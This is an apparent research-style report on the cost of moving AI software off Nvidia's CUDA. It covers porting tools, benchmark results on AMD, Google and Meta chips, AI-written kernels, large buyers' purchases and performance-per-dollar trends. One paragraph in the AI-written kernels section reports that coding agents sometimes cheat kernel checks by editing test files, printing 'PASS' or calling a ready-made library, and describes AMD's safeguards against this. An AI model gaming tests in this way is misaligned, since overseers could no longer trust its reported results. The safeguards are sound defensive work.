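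Renaming functions isn't enough when the code relies on details of Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia GPUs run threads in warps of 32, while AMD GPUs use groups of 32 or 64, depending on the design. Suppose a kernel adds up one number from each thread in a warp. Each thread adds the number held by the thread 16 places ahead to its own, then repeats this for 8, 4, 2 and 1 places. After these five steps, the first thread has the total of 32 numbers, which is the right answer on an Nvidia chip. In an AMD group of 64, the first thread still has only the total of the first 32, so the program gives a wrong result without an error message.

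Kernels that contain PTX or use Nvidia's tensor-core instructions directly also need manual work. Someone who has only the compiled program, without its source code, cannot use HIP to port it.

### ZLUDA and Nvidia's licence

ZLUDA is an open-source project that lets compiled CUDA programs run on AMD GPUs. It replaces Nvidia's driver. When the program calls CUDA to reserve memory or start a kernel, ZLUDA intercepts the call and carries out the equivalent operation using AMD's software. It also finds the PTX inside the program and compiles it for the AMD chip.

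To run a program correctly, ZLUDA has to reproduce every CUDA function the program uses, including those in closed libraries. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which ZLUDA correctly translated only about 2.5% of the assembly patterns in a benchmark. That figure measures low-level code patterns, not working programs, but it shows how much there is to cover. ZLUDA's documentation lists only consumer chips as supported, the Radeon RX 5000 series and newer, and developers don't train large models on those.

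ZLUDA has also struggled for money. Intel and AMD each supported it for a while, but in 2024 its developer withdrew the code AMD had paid for, after AMD objected to its publication. A new sponsor then funded a rewrite. Tom's Hardware reports in *CUDA emulator for AMD GPUs Zluda loses funding with v6 release* that the project lost its commercial funding with version 6 and became a hobby project again. Open Source For You's *ZLUDA v6 Update Brings Nvidia PhysX Boost To AMD Radeon GPUs* (2026) dates that release to 29 June.

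Nvidia's licence adds a legal risk. An earlier version (NVIDIA, 2020) banned reverse engineering the CUDA software itself. Nvidia extended the ban to translation layers in 2021, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Halts The Use of CUDA On Other Platforms*. The new clause forbids decompiling or disassembling the output of Nvidia's tools "for the purpose of translating such output artifacts to target a non-NVIDIA platform." Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* reports that the clause appears in the licence files that come with CUDA 11.6 and later, but not in those for 11.4 and 11.5.

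The wording is broad, because the output of Nvidia's tools includes programs that other people wrote. But the clause doesn't mention source code, so developers can still convert their own code to HIP and use a different compiler. The clause may be hard to enforce in the EU, where the law permits some decompilation for compatibility regardless of the contract. Even so, a large company would have good reason not to build its business on ZLUDA.

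### A neutral intermediate code

Yang and colleagues propose replacing PTX with a vendor-neutral intermediate code that does not depend on a particular warp size. Their system, hetGPU, compiles CUDA source into this code. When the program starts, hetGPU checks which chip is present and translates the code for it. On an Nvidia GPU it produces PTX, which Nvidia's closed driver then compiles. For AMD and Intel chips it produces SPIR-V, a standard intermediate code that several makers' drivers accept.

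hetGPU also supports chips from Tenstorrent, which have no warps. Each Tenstorrent core runs its own instructions and has a vector unit that works on 32 numbers at once. hetGPU makes one core imitate a warp by giving each thread one position in the vector unit. When the threads take different branches, it switches off the positions that don't need the current one.

hetGPU can move a running program from one maker's chip to another's. It pauses the program at a barrier, a point where all the threads in a block must wait for one another, and saves the values each thread is working on. The program then resumes from that point on the other chip.

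hetGPU needs a program's source code once, to produce the neutral version, so it can't port old CUDA programs whose source is missing or run closed libraries such as cuBLAS on an AMD chip. It is also a research prototype that has had only preliminary tests.

### SYCL and oneAPI

The Khronos Group, an industry consortium, publishes SYCL, a standard for writing GPU programs in ordinary C++. Any company can write a compiler for it. Intel's compiler, part of its oneAPI software collection, usually produces SPIR-V. SYCL has shared governance and runs on several makers' chips, but porting existing CUDA code to SYCL takes more rewriting than porting it to HIP.

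Programs written to a shared standard can still behave differently across compilers and chips. For *Evaluating Application Characteristics for GPU Portability Layer Selection* (2026), Atif, Bhattacharya and colleagues moved several particle-physics programs to SYCL and other portable systems. When several parts of a program launched kernels at the same time, some SYCL compilers ran them side by side and others ran them one after another. On AMD chips, no version of SYCL seemed able to run them side by side. One program with large, automatically generated kernels sometimes took more than 1,000 times as long to compile for Intel GPUs as it did with other compilers. Intel was working on the problem.

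Libraries were another obstacle, because Nvidia, AMD and Intel each have fast routines for random numbers and Fourier transforms, but programs have to call each company's routines differently. Atif and colleagues helped build a common interface for random numbers, which did not yet cover Fourier transforms.

These programs aren't neural networks, so the compile times may have little bearing on AI. The library problem does apply, because SYCL standardises the language, while much of an AI program's speed comes from tuned libraries for matrix multiplication and attention.

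### Triton

In CUDA, a programmer describes what a single thread does. In Triton, an open-source language that OpenAI released in 2021, the programmer describes what happens to a whole tile, or block of numbers. The following kernels both add two lists of numbers. The CUDA version adapts an example from Yang and colleagues:

```cpp
__global__ void add(float *x, float *y, float *out, int n) {
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
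    if (i < n) out[i] = x[i] + y[i];
}
```

The Triton version adapts one from Ringlein and colleagues:

```python
@triton.jit
def add(x, y, out, n, BLOCK: tl.constexpr):
    i = tl.program_id(0) * BLOCK + tl.arange(0, BLOCK)
    mask = i < n
    total = tl.load(x + i, mask=mask) + tl.load(y + i, mask=mask)
    tl.store(out + i, total, mask=mask)
```

Suppose each list has 1,000 numbers and the block size is 256. The CUDA version starts four blocks of 256 threads. In each thread, `i` is a single position in the list, and the `if` stops the last 24 of the 1,024 threads from reading past the end. The Triton version starts four copies of the program. In each copy, `i` is a list of 256 positions, and the mask replaces the `if`.

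Addition is about equally easy to write in CUDA and Triton, but matrix multiplication is much easier in Triton. A Triton programmer can multiply two tiles with `tl.dot(a, b)`, and the compiler decides which thread holds which number, when to copy data into the SM's local memory and which matrix instruction to use. In CUDA the programmer makes most of these decisions, often for one generation of chips. Because Triton leaves these decisions to the compiler, the same kernel can use tensor cores on an Nvidia GPU and matrix cores on an AMD one.

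A kernel that runs on two different chips won't necessarily be fast on both. A tile size that suits one chip may be too large for the other's local memory, or too small to keep that chip busy. Autotuning compiles the kernel with many settings, times each version and keeps the fastest. Ringlein and colleagues say that developers still use autotuning too little, mainly because it takes so long. Their own attention kernel therefore uses simple stored rules to choose its settings. It is now the default on AMD GPUs in vLLM, a popular program for running language models.

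Many developers use Triton without writing Triton code, because PyTorch's `torch.compile` function records the operations in a model and can generate Triton kernels for them automatically. vLLM uses this approach for the simpler layers, but attention often still depends on hand-tuned libraries that work with only one maker's chips.

### XLA and PyTorch on TPUs

Google compiles models for its TPUs with XLA. The compiler starts from a description of the model in StableHLO, an intermediate code that is higher-level than CUDA kernels and has instructions such as "multiply these two matrices" that don't refer to any particular chip. XLA then merges steps, plans the traffic between chips and produces machine code. Translating CUDA kernels for TPUs would make little sense because TPUs have no CUDA-style threads.

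Google designed its own framework, JAX, to work with XLA. PyTorch fits less well with XLA, which works best when it receives many operations before it starts compiling. PyTorch normally runs in eager mode, executing each operation as soon as the Python program reaches it. Developers like this because they can print an intermediate result or choose the next step based on its value.

PyTorch/XLA, which Google introduced in 2020, handled this by delaying the work, as in this example adapted from PyTorch's developer forum:

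```python
b = torch.cos(a)     # only recorded
c = torch.sin(b)     # only recorded
torch_xla.sync()     # compiled and executed here
```

*Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) lists the drawbacks of PyTorch/XLA: developers had to mark which parts of a program to compile, compiling was very slow, and the software struggled to keep up with changes in PyTorch. PyTorch/XLA gained an experimental eager mode only in version 2.4.

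Google began work on the replacement, TorchTPU, in mid-2025 with Meta's PyTorch team, announced it in April 2026 and published the source code on 20 October. To move a model from an Nvidia GPU to a TPU, a developer changes `.to("cuda")` to `.to("tpu")`. TorchTPU uses a slot that PyTorch reserves for new kinds of hardware, so the check that sends a multiplication to cuBLAS on an Nvidia GPU sends it to TorchTPU on a TPU.

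*TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes three eager modes. Debug Eager runs one operation at a time and waits for each to finish, which is slow but makes errors easy to find. Strict Eager also sends operations one at a time but, like PyTorch on a GPU, doesn't wait for each to finish. Fused Eager combines neighbouring operations into larger pieces before sending them to the chip. For the highest speed, developers can use `torch.compile`, which records the model's operations as a graph. TorchTPU translates the graph into StableHLO and passes it to XLA, bypassing the part of PyTorch that generates Triton kernels.

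Simpson reports that TorchTPU supports about 450 of PyTorch's basic operations and that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face ran on it without modification. Some of Google's largest cloud customers already use it in production. This is good evidence that ordinary PyTorch models will run on a TPU, but Simpson also says that changing one word won't bring them to peak speed.

Some models have dimensions that suit GPUs better than TPUs. Basile and colleagues often see attention layers that work with matrices 64 numbers wide, while current TPUs are most efficient at widths of 128 or 256. Changing the width changes the model itself, so it is easiest before training. XLA often had to recompile the model when the input length changed, a problem Google was still working on in April. Developers with their own CUDA kernels have to rewrite them, for example in Google's kernel language, Pallas.

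TorchTPU also makes it easier to serve models on TPUs. In July 2026 the open-source serving program SGLang still needed a separate JAX-based version for TPUs, according to LMSYS's *RadixArk Joins Forces with Google to Bring Full SGLang Features to TPUs* (2026). TorchTPU lets SGLang and vLLM reuse the model code they already have for GPUs, as SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* explains.

As Google published TorchTPU, Amazon opened a public test of TorchNeuron, which connects PyTorch to Trainium, according to EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026). PyTorch/XLA had supported TPUs, GPUs and Trainium through one compiler, but Google and Amazon are now building separate connections from PyTorch to their own chips.

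Both Google and Meta benefit from this arrangement, because Google wants to sell more TPU capacity and Meta buys chips from several makers. *TorchTPU*, a joint presentation (van Greunen, Basile and Ko, 2026), calls mixed fleets of chips "the new standard". The TorchTPU software is open source, but the code that produces the TPU's machine instructions is in a closed Google library. A customer who moves from CUDA to TPUs therefore exchanges Nvidia's closed lower layers for Google's, but can move the model back as long as it stays in ordinary PyTorch.

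## What it costs to leave CUDA: the measurements

AMD's best chip of 2025, the MI355X, has 12% higher peak 16-bit throughput than Nvidia's B300. Yet in the last quarter of that year, Nvidia shipped about 13 times as much computing power as AMD. Del Sozzo and colleagues credit much of Nvidia's success to CUDA and its libraries, which they consider ahead of AMD's and Intel's software in efficiency, number of users and support from outside frameworks. They didn't measure the software, so an estimate of how much it matters has to come from other studies.

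The MI355X isn't clearly a better chip than Nvidia's B300. Its rated power is 27% higher, so its 16-bit peak per watt is about 12% lower. At 4 bits, *HIPKITTENS* (Hu, Wadsworth and colleagues, 2025) lists its peak as 10.1 petaFLOP/s, while Nvidia lists 15 for the B300. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that AMD's accelerators up to the MI355X connect directly only in groups of eight. Nvidia's racks connect 72. A customer with perfect software for both chips could still sensibly choose Nvidia, especially for large mixture-of-experts models.

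### Code shaped for Nvidia's chips

Hu and colleagues at Stanford, AMD and the University of California, San Diego, measured how well AMD's existing kernels used the MI355X, and built HipKittens, a set of C++ building blocks for writing faster ones. The existing kernels did worst on the backward pass of attention in Llama-style models. The backward pass is the part of training that works out how each weight should change. The paper's introduction reports that the versions in AMD's AITER library and in PyTorch reached 30% and 24% of the best speed. The detailed results show a smaller gap. The HipKittens version was 1.8 to 2.5 times as fast as the existing kernels, which means they reached 40 to 56% of its speed. On either set of figures, a developer who trained a model with AMD's stock software lost about half of the chip's achievable speed in that step, or more.

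A handful of experts write AMD's fastest kernels in assembly, choosing the chip's instructions one by one. Their kernels for the most popular operations are excellent, but there are too few experts to cover the rest.

Copying Nvidia's methods doesn't solve the problem. In a typical fast kernel for an Nvidia chip, some warps only fetch data while others do the arithmetic, and the fetching warps hand most of their registers over to the rest. An AMD chip divides the registers evenly among all groups of threads for as long as the kernel runs. The fetching groups therefore hold on to registers they barely use, and the kernel has to work on smaller tiles. Hu and colleagues timed the product of two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices of 16-bit numbers with several arrangements:

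| Chip | Arrangement | Tile | Speed (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI355X | 4 groups fetch, 8 calculate | 128 × 256 | 893 |
| MI355X | 4 groups fetch, 12 calculate | 192 × 256 | 1,278 |
| MI355X | 8 groups do both | 192 × 256 | 1,281 |
| MI355X | 8 groups do both | 256 × 256 | 1,610 |
| Nvidia B200 | Nvidia's CUTLASS library | 256 × 256 | 1,570 |

The second and third rows are almost equal, so the slowdown comes from the smaller tile rather than from dividing up the work. In the fastest AMD version, groups work in pairs and take turns, one fetching data while the other calculates.

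With that kernel, AMD's MI355X is 3% faster than Nvidia's B200. Based on the peak speeds that Hu and colleagues list, 2.5 and 2.2 petaFLOP/s, it should be 14% faster, but it reaches 64% of its peak while the B200 reaches 71%. Good software can therefore make AMD's chip about as fast as Nvidia's on large matrix multiplications, but AMD still loses most of its theoretical advantage.

AMD's compiler is another obstacle. In some kernels it can't feed half of the registers directly into matrix instructions, although the hardware allows it, so it adds instructions that only copy data. When Hu and colleagues bypassed the compiler and assigned the registers themselves, one attention kernel ran 20% faster. On AMD hardware, the HipKittens matrix multiplication was 1.3 to 3 times as fast as the one in Triton, which lets the same kernel run on both Nvidia and AMD chips. A portable kernel may therefore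 run at as little as a third of the available speed.

The final gains in performance can take much more code. A simple version of the 8-bit matrix multiplication has 48 lines in its main loop, and a finely tuned one has 183 and is 3% faster. For one attention kernel, tripling the code from 331 to 989 lines improved performance by 22%. Nvidia's chips have needed this kind of effort too. According to Hu and colleagues, the H100 had been out for two years before anyone released open-source attention kernels that made full use of it.

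Less regular programs can lose much more in a port. Osborne, Naumchyk and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Vendor Gap*, moved parts of Awkward Array to AMD GPUs. Particle physicists use this library for lists of varying length, such as the particles from each collision. Its most important kernel takes a list of positions and copies the value found at each one:

```
to[i] = from[carry[i]]
```

Neighbouring threads may read from distant parts of memory. The straightforward version works well on Nvidia's chips, but Osborne and colleagues report that a direct translation to HIP was 5 to 10 times slower. Each AMD group has 64 threads, twice as many as an Nvidia warp, so more scattered reads share the cache at once and more threads wait whenever a group splits at a branch. They fixed this by moving conditions out of the inner loop, reading four numbers at a time and using fewer registers. They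 also found that merging two steps into one kernel, which usually helps on Nvidia GPUs, was often slower on AMD's than running two separate kernels.

There is less evidence for the factor of 5 to 10 than for the HipKittens results. Osborne and colleagues write that the improved kernels match their CUDA counterparts, but their published timings compare AMD GPUs with ordinary processors (two MI210s were 1.03 to 12.5 times as fast as 128 CPU cores) and don't include the same kernel on both AMD and Nvidia GPUs. Few AI developers should expect such a large loss, because neural networks spend most of their time on regular matrix multiplications. Recommendation systems, with their huge lookup tables, are probably the closest case.

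AMD has removed one cause of these problems in its 2026 design. Shan and colleagues report that the MI455X runs threads in groups of 32, like Nvidia's chips, and has a unit for moving blocks of data that is almost identical to Nvidia's, so code written for Nvidia GPUs should fit it better. But the MI455X also has a completely different instruction set from the MI355X, so AMD has to rewrite and test many of its kernels again. Nvidia's Rubin, by contrast, has an instruction set very similar to Blackwell's.

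### Porting to a chip that isn't a GPU

Meta's MTIA-2i accelerator differs far more from an Nvidia GPU than any AMD chip does. It has 64 processing elements, each with two small processor cores. The cores issue commands to separate units for matrix multiplication, other arithmetic and data transfer, and each command covers a whole block of numbers. The chip has no warps, and software has to plan when data enters and leaves local memory, which a GPU's caches and schedulers largely handle.

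*Triton for MTIA* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta wrote a Triton compiler for its MTIA-2i chip and moved 16 kernels from GPUs to the chip. The kernels ranged from simple rearrangements of data to versions of attention. Eleven ran directly and were fast enough to use. Two more calculated memory addresses in a way that the compiler couldn't turn into block transfers, and one gave results outside the accepted error because the chip handles mixed number formats differently. These three needed only small changes. The remaining two were too complex for the compiler to optimise, so Meta's engineers reorganised them to suit the chip.

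Some of the kernels had also relied on GPU behavior that Triton doesn't guarantee. The Triton addition kernel shown earlier uses a mask to skip positions past the end of a list. Triton doesn't specify what those positions then contain. Certain GPU compilers fill them with zeros, while Meta's compiler left whatever was already in memory. The addition kernel would still work, because it never stores the skipped positions. But a kernel that sums a whole block would give the right total on the GPU and a meaningless one on the MTIA-2i. Meta fixed the affected kernels, and the corrected versions still ran on GPUs.

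Zhu and colleagues' matrix multiplication kernels in Triton reached more than 80% of the roofline limit, about the same as C++ kernels that experts had tuned by hand. But the Triton kernels used special commands that Meta had added to the language for its own chip, so they are no longer portable. Triton kernels came to cover half of the layers across about 60 types of model in production.

Sixteen is a small sample, but 11 out of 16 suggests that Triton can greatly reduce the work needed for each additional kernel. The compiler itself takes a lot of work up front. Meta had to write most of it from scratch, after giving up on an earlier language of its own that only the most experienced programmers could use, and the paper has 43 authors. That much work makes sense for very few companies other than those that run their own chips at large scale.

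### Faster software for the same chip

In its first article on AMD's software, SemiAnalysis gave the company no chance of closing the gap with Nvidia. Six months later it saw a meaningful chance, and in July 2026 Shan and colleagues raised that to "a great chance", provided AMD deals with a manufacturing risk and a testing risk.

SemiAnalysis' public benchmark, InferenceX, repeatedly measures how fast chips serve open models as the chips' software improves. Its published examples include three on the MI355X: *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference*, *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* and *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang*.

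| Model | Measure | Before | After | Gain | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | tokens per second for each user | 6.6 | 78.9 | 12-fold | one fix to vLLM |
| Qwen3.5 397B | tokens per second per GPU | 192 | 3,660 | 19-fold | 13 weeks of updates |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | tokens per second per GPU | 20.4 | 2,256 | 110-fold | 26 days of updates |

These gains mainly reflect how bad the starting points were. The 20.4 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V4-Pro was measured the day after the model's release, when it barely ran on AMD's chips. A buyer needs to know how far AMD is behind Nvidia when a new model comes out, and how long it takes to catch up. This lag has shrunk a great deal. AMD took many months to approach Nvidia's speed on DeepSeek-R1. On MiniMax-M3, a 2026 model, AMD says it took the lead within days of the launch and that Nvidia then caught up quickly. Shan and colleagues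 agree that the MI355X now matches the B200 on this model.

The comparison looks worse for AMD when a model runs on many servers. Large AI companies often process prompts on one set of GPUs and generate replies on another, because the first job depends on arithmetic and the second on memory bandwidth. They also spread a model's experts over dozens of GPUs. According to Shan and colleagues, open software for Nvidia's chips has combined these two methods since early 2024, while the first public instructions for combining them on AMD's chips appeared in January 2026.

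AMD's versions of these methods often worked separately but failed when combined. Until March 2026, DeepSeek-R1 scored close to zero on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths, when AMD's split setup also used a particular way of dividing up attention. It scored over 95% without it. AMD fixed that fault, but in July another still lowered the score from about 94% to 80% when the system handled exactly 64 requests at once. Shan and colleagues report that AMD declined to prioritise a fix. Speed tests don't reveal such faults, because a system can produce fluent wrong answers as fast as right ones.

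Better automatic testing would catch more of them, but AMD lacks the hardware to run it. According to Shan and colleagues, AMD's engineers complain most about not getting enough of their own company's GPUs. AMD was adding about 8,000 during the second half of 2026, which would still leave its engineers with less than a tenth of the stable capacity that Nvidia's developers have.

### Kernels written by AI

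Writing kernels suits AI agents because a computer can check the result. An agent can keep revising a kernel until it compiles, produces the same output as the original PyTorch code and runs fast enough.

In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that its Claude Mythos Preview model had helped to get prompt processing for an internal model running at a usable speed on the MI355X in about three days, according to Sina's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026). Claude reportedly ported or wrote nearly 100% of the kernels with little human help. Anthropic said the traditional approach takes 6 to 12 months, often with dozens of engineers. *Anthropic launches IPO roadshow with $64B fundraising goal* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company was then on a roadshow for a share sale, aiming to raise $64 billion.

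A note in the investor material limits the claim to that one model, that one chip and the processing of prompts. The claim doesn't cover training, the rest of inference or every performance optimisation. Downing (2026) describes the same scope in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*.

The comparison with 6 to 12 months is probably unfair, because bringing up a whole chip platform involves much more than prompt processing. Prompt processing may also be one of the easier parts, because it consists largely of big matrix multiplications, for which AMD already has good kernels. AMD's software has had the most trouble with coordinating many GPUs. "Usable" could also mean well below the speed that Anthropic gets from its other chips. A company that is selling shares also has a strong incentive to pick its most impressive result.

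Still, other evidence makes a very fast first port believable. SemiAnalysis uses Claude Code and Codex, two AI coding agents, to get new models running on the day they are released. The agents launch the tests, trace errors into the serving software and propose fixes. Shan and colleagues say a team of two and a half engineers could not have done this three to six months earlier. They also report that Tom Brown, who runs computing at Anthropic, used Claude over a weekend to get the company's inference software working on AMD hardware. This may well be the project that Anthropic later presented to investors.

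Smaller models are much less reliable. *AMDKernelVault* (Liu, Huang et al., 2026) describes how AMD collected about 62,000 HIP kernels and 40,000 Triton kernels written by AI models. Each had to compile, run on an AMD GPU and match a PyTorch reference to within a small error. AMD then used them to train Qwen3-8B, an open model small enough to run on a single GPU. The trained model translated PyTorch code into a correct HIP kernel on the first try 34% of the time, the best result among the models compared, though not all of its kernels were the fastest. AMD didn't simply convert existing CUDA kernels with hipify, because the results can keep tile sizes chosen for Nvidia's chips and run slowly.

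The checks need protection because agents sometimes cheat. Shan and colleagues read the code of AMD's kernel-writing tools and found that much of it guards against cheating. One tool discards any changes agents make to the test files. Another looks for programs that just print "PASS" and bans agents from calling a ready-made AMD library instead of writing the kernel. With such protections, AMD's agent GEAK achieved a verified gain of about 22% in the overall speed of one model on the MI355X, but on another kind of kernel it did not get past about 10%.

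Agents also make AMD's shortage of test machines worse, because one engineer can direct dozens of them and each needs GPUs to test its code. But AMD's compiler and most of its kernels are open source, which Shan and colleagues think gives it an advantage, since an agent can read and modify them. Nvidia can use agents too, but they should be more useful to the company that is behind, because a kernel that already runs near the chip's limit can't get much faster.

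### What the largest buyers have done

If AI can write kernels this quickly, the cost of leaving CUDA may be falling sharply, and customers may soon choose chips by price alone. The alternative view is that software was only part of Nvidia's lead, and that the rest comes from building, connecting and delivering racks in large numbers.

For the biggest companies, the labour of porting was never a large expense. If a port took 50 engineers a year, at $1 million each (invented figures), it would cost $50 million. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). If worse kernels made all that computing 10% slower, making up the difference would cost about $1 billion every six months, or 20 times as much as the port. A big buyer should therefore care more about the final speed and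 the year of waiting than about the engineers' salaries. A university group can't spend anything close to $50 million and has to accept whatever speed the stock software provides, so kernel-writing agents could make a bigger difference there.

The purchases of 2026 show that large developers are willing to leave Nvidia for part of their computing:

- AMD will supply Anthropic with up to 2 gigawatts of MI450-series GPUs in Helios racks. Anthropic already used the MI355X. James (2026), in *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*, reports that the first gigawatt is due in the first half of 2027. (One gigawatt would run about 900,000 B300s if the GPUs used all of it, which they never do.)
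- Microsoft gave up on AMD after the MI300X because of poor software and unreliable memory chips, and skipped the next two models. Shan and colleagues report that it will now install Helios racks.
- Meta uses Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and its own MTIA chips, in order to cut costs and avoid depending on one supplier, according to Zhang, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting for Hardware Diversity*.
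- Anthropic's contracts for Google's TPUs and for GPUs add up to $800 billion, by Downing's account. That total isn't all a loss for Nvidia, since it covers GPUs in general.

The orders for AMD's systems don't prove that customers now consider them equal to Nvidia's, because AMD presumably needs to offer generous terms to win the business. It is investing up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and it has promised its own shares to OpenAI and Meta, depending on how much they buy. Shan and colleagues calculate that these shares could be worth about 105% of what the customers pay for the racks, if AMD's share price reaches $600 and the customers buy the full amount. Most of Meta's orders are also less relevant to frontier AI than they look, because they are for a version of the MI455X with half the processing dies and half the memory stacks. Meta's engineers chose this version for recommendation systems,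 and Shan and colleagues consider it terrible for language models.

TPUs are evidence that CUDA compatibility doesn't decide sales. AMD has spent a decade making its software resemble CUDA, while Google's chips can't run CUDA-style kernels. Yet Google shipped more than four times as much computing power as AMD in the last quarter of 2025. Google uses much of it for its own products, with software it wrote for the purpose, so the comparison is weak evidence about ordinary customers. But Anthropic, an outside customer, has also committed to TPUs on a large scale.

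Manufacturing is AMD's more immediate problem. On paper, its new Helios rack is again ahead of Nvidia's, with 15% more peak speed than Vera Rubin at both 4 and 8 bits and 50% more memory (AMD, 2026). Shan and colleagues found that Helios is hard to build. Signals between its GPUs and switches fade so much along the copper cables that up to 85% of the links need an extra chip to restore them, adding more than 550 chips to each rack. The switch trays also contain 1,728 internal cables, any of which can fail during assembly. Nvidia had similar trouble with cables inside its Blackwell racks and removed most of them from the Rubin design. AMD also has to buy its switches from Broadcom, the only company selling one fast enough, while Nvidia designs a switch to match its own GPUs.

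In July AMD said Helios was in production, but Shan and colleagues said output was increasing slowly and expected Rubin to reach customers in volume first. By December Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month. The software for Helios was also unfinished in July. PyTorch support existed only in a form that no released version of ROCm could use, and AMD had postponed nightly tests of the main open serving programs on the MI455X until October. No part of the stack could yet spread a model's experts across the rack.

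## Performance per dollar, and who can train and run frontier models

A company choosing between Nvidia, AMD and Google ultimately wants to know how much computing its money will buy. Epoch AI tracks this by adding up the peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter and dividing it by what buyers paid:

$$\text{performance per dollar}=\frac{\sum_i \text{TPP}_i\times\text{units}_i}{\sum_i \text{price}_i\times\text{units}_i}$$

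Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the number format, which offsets the speed gained by using shorter numbers. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, so its TPP is about 15,800 trillion in both formats. At its 2025 price of $26,000, the H100 provides about 610 billion bit-operations per second per dollar.

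From 2023 to 2025, the average dollar bought 49% more performance each year after inflation (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%). At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. Growth was about 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went on H100s, and then rose to roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. The spending shares below are calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly figures.

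| Chip | Performance per dollar, end of 2025 (H100 = 1) | Share of spending, spring 2024 | Share of spending, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 70% | 1% |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | – | 26% |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | – | 53% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | – | 3% |
| All others | 2.42 | 29% | 15% |

A three-year period with only one big change of chip generation is a weak basis for a forecast. Growth calculated from only the first and last quarters is about 40% a year, not 49%. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the doubling time since the early 2010s at about 2.5 years, or growth of 32% a year.

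Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, in constant dollars, and has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. But the factor of 200 is based on the GB300's 4-bit speed, which is unusually high relative to its 16-bit speed. At 16 bits, the GB300 is about 120 times as fast as the P100, and a dollar buys only about 22 times as much performance. A developer who still trains in 16 bits would get slightly less performance per dollar from the GB300 than from the older GB200 (about 1.55 on the table's scale, compared with 1.76).

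### Why Google's and Amazon's chips look so cheap

In the table, Google's TPU v6e offers two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Much of this gap comes from how Epoch AI prices the chips. Google and Amazon did not sell their chips during this period, so Epoch AI uses what they paid their manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include its profit. If Google had sold the TPU v6e for two and a half times what it paid, the chip would have offered no more performance per dollar than the GB300.

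Google saves money by using its own TPUs, but an outside customer who rents one also pays Google's margin. Epoch AI plans to adjust its price figures now that Google also sells TPUs.

Smaller developers usually rent, and rental prices rose in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that GPUs for rent on demand were sold out. Prices were still rising in the autumn. According to IntuitionLabs, Amazon raised its hourly price for H100s reserved in advance from $5.19 to $5.97 between August and October. The four-year-old H100 became more expensive to rent even as newer chips offered more for the money, because better chips make renting cheaper only if supply keeps up with demand.

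### Why training still gets more expensive

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training 3.5-fold. Cheaper chips explain most of the difference between the two rates:

$$\frac{5}{1.49}\approx 3.4$$

Over five years at these rates, training compute grows 3,125-fold while a dollar buys only about seven times as much computing, so the cost of training rises more than 400-fold. The close match between 3.4 and 3.5 is partly coincidence, because the 49% figure covers only the years since 2023 and training also requires servers, networks and electricity. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* accordingly names larger numbers of chips as the most likely main driver of growth in training compute since 2018, ahead of longer training runs and better hardware.

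Older data show a slower rise in cost. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of frontier training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. It put the cost of training GPT-4 at $40 million and predicted that the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Growth of 3.5-fold a year from the same starting point would bring the cost of that run to nearly $5 billion.

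Both figures are hard to check because developers now disclose so little. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That is 24 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released 2.3 years earlier, and implies growth of just under fourfold a year. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the trend is fourfold to sixfold a year.

### The price of 10<sup>26</sup> operations

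Suppose a developer wants to do 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, and gets 40% of the chips' peak speed in practice. With H100s at 16 bits, the number of chips it needs is:

$$\frac{10^{26}}{989\times10^{12}\times 0.4\times 7.776\times10^{6}}\approx 32{,}500$$

With Blackwell chips that have a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, it needs about 14,300.

The assumed 40% is slightly optimistic. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, which have the same 16-bit peak as the H100. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so DeepSeek achieved about 33% of the peak. At 33%, the developer would need about 39,000 H100s.

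| | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed | 32,500 | 14,300 |
| Price per chip | $26,000 | about $37,000 |
| Price of all the chips | $845 million | about $530 million |
| Value the chips lose in 90 days | $67 million | $42 million |
| Rated power of the chips | 23 megawatts | 14 megawatts |

The Blackwell price is the GB200 price implied by Epoch AI's table. The number of chips falls by 56%, but their total price falls by only 37% because each chip costs more.

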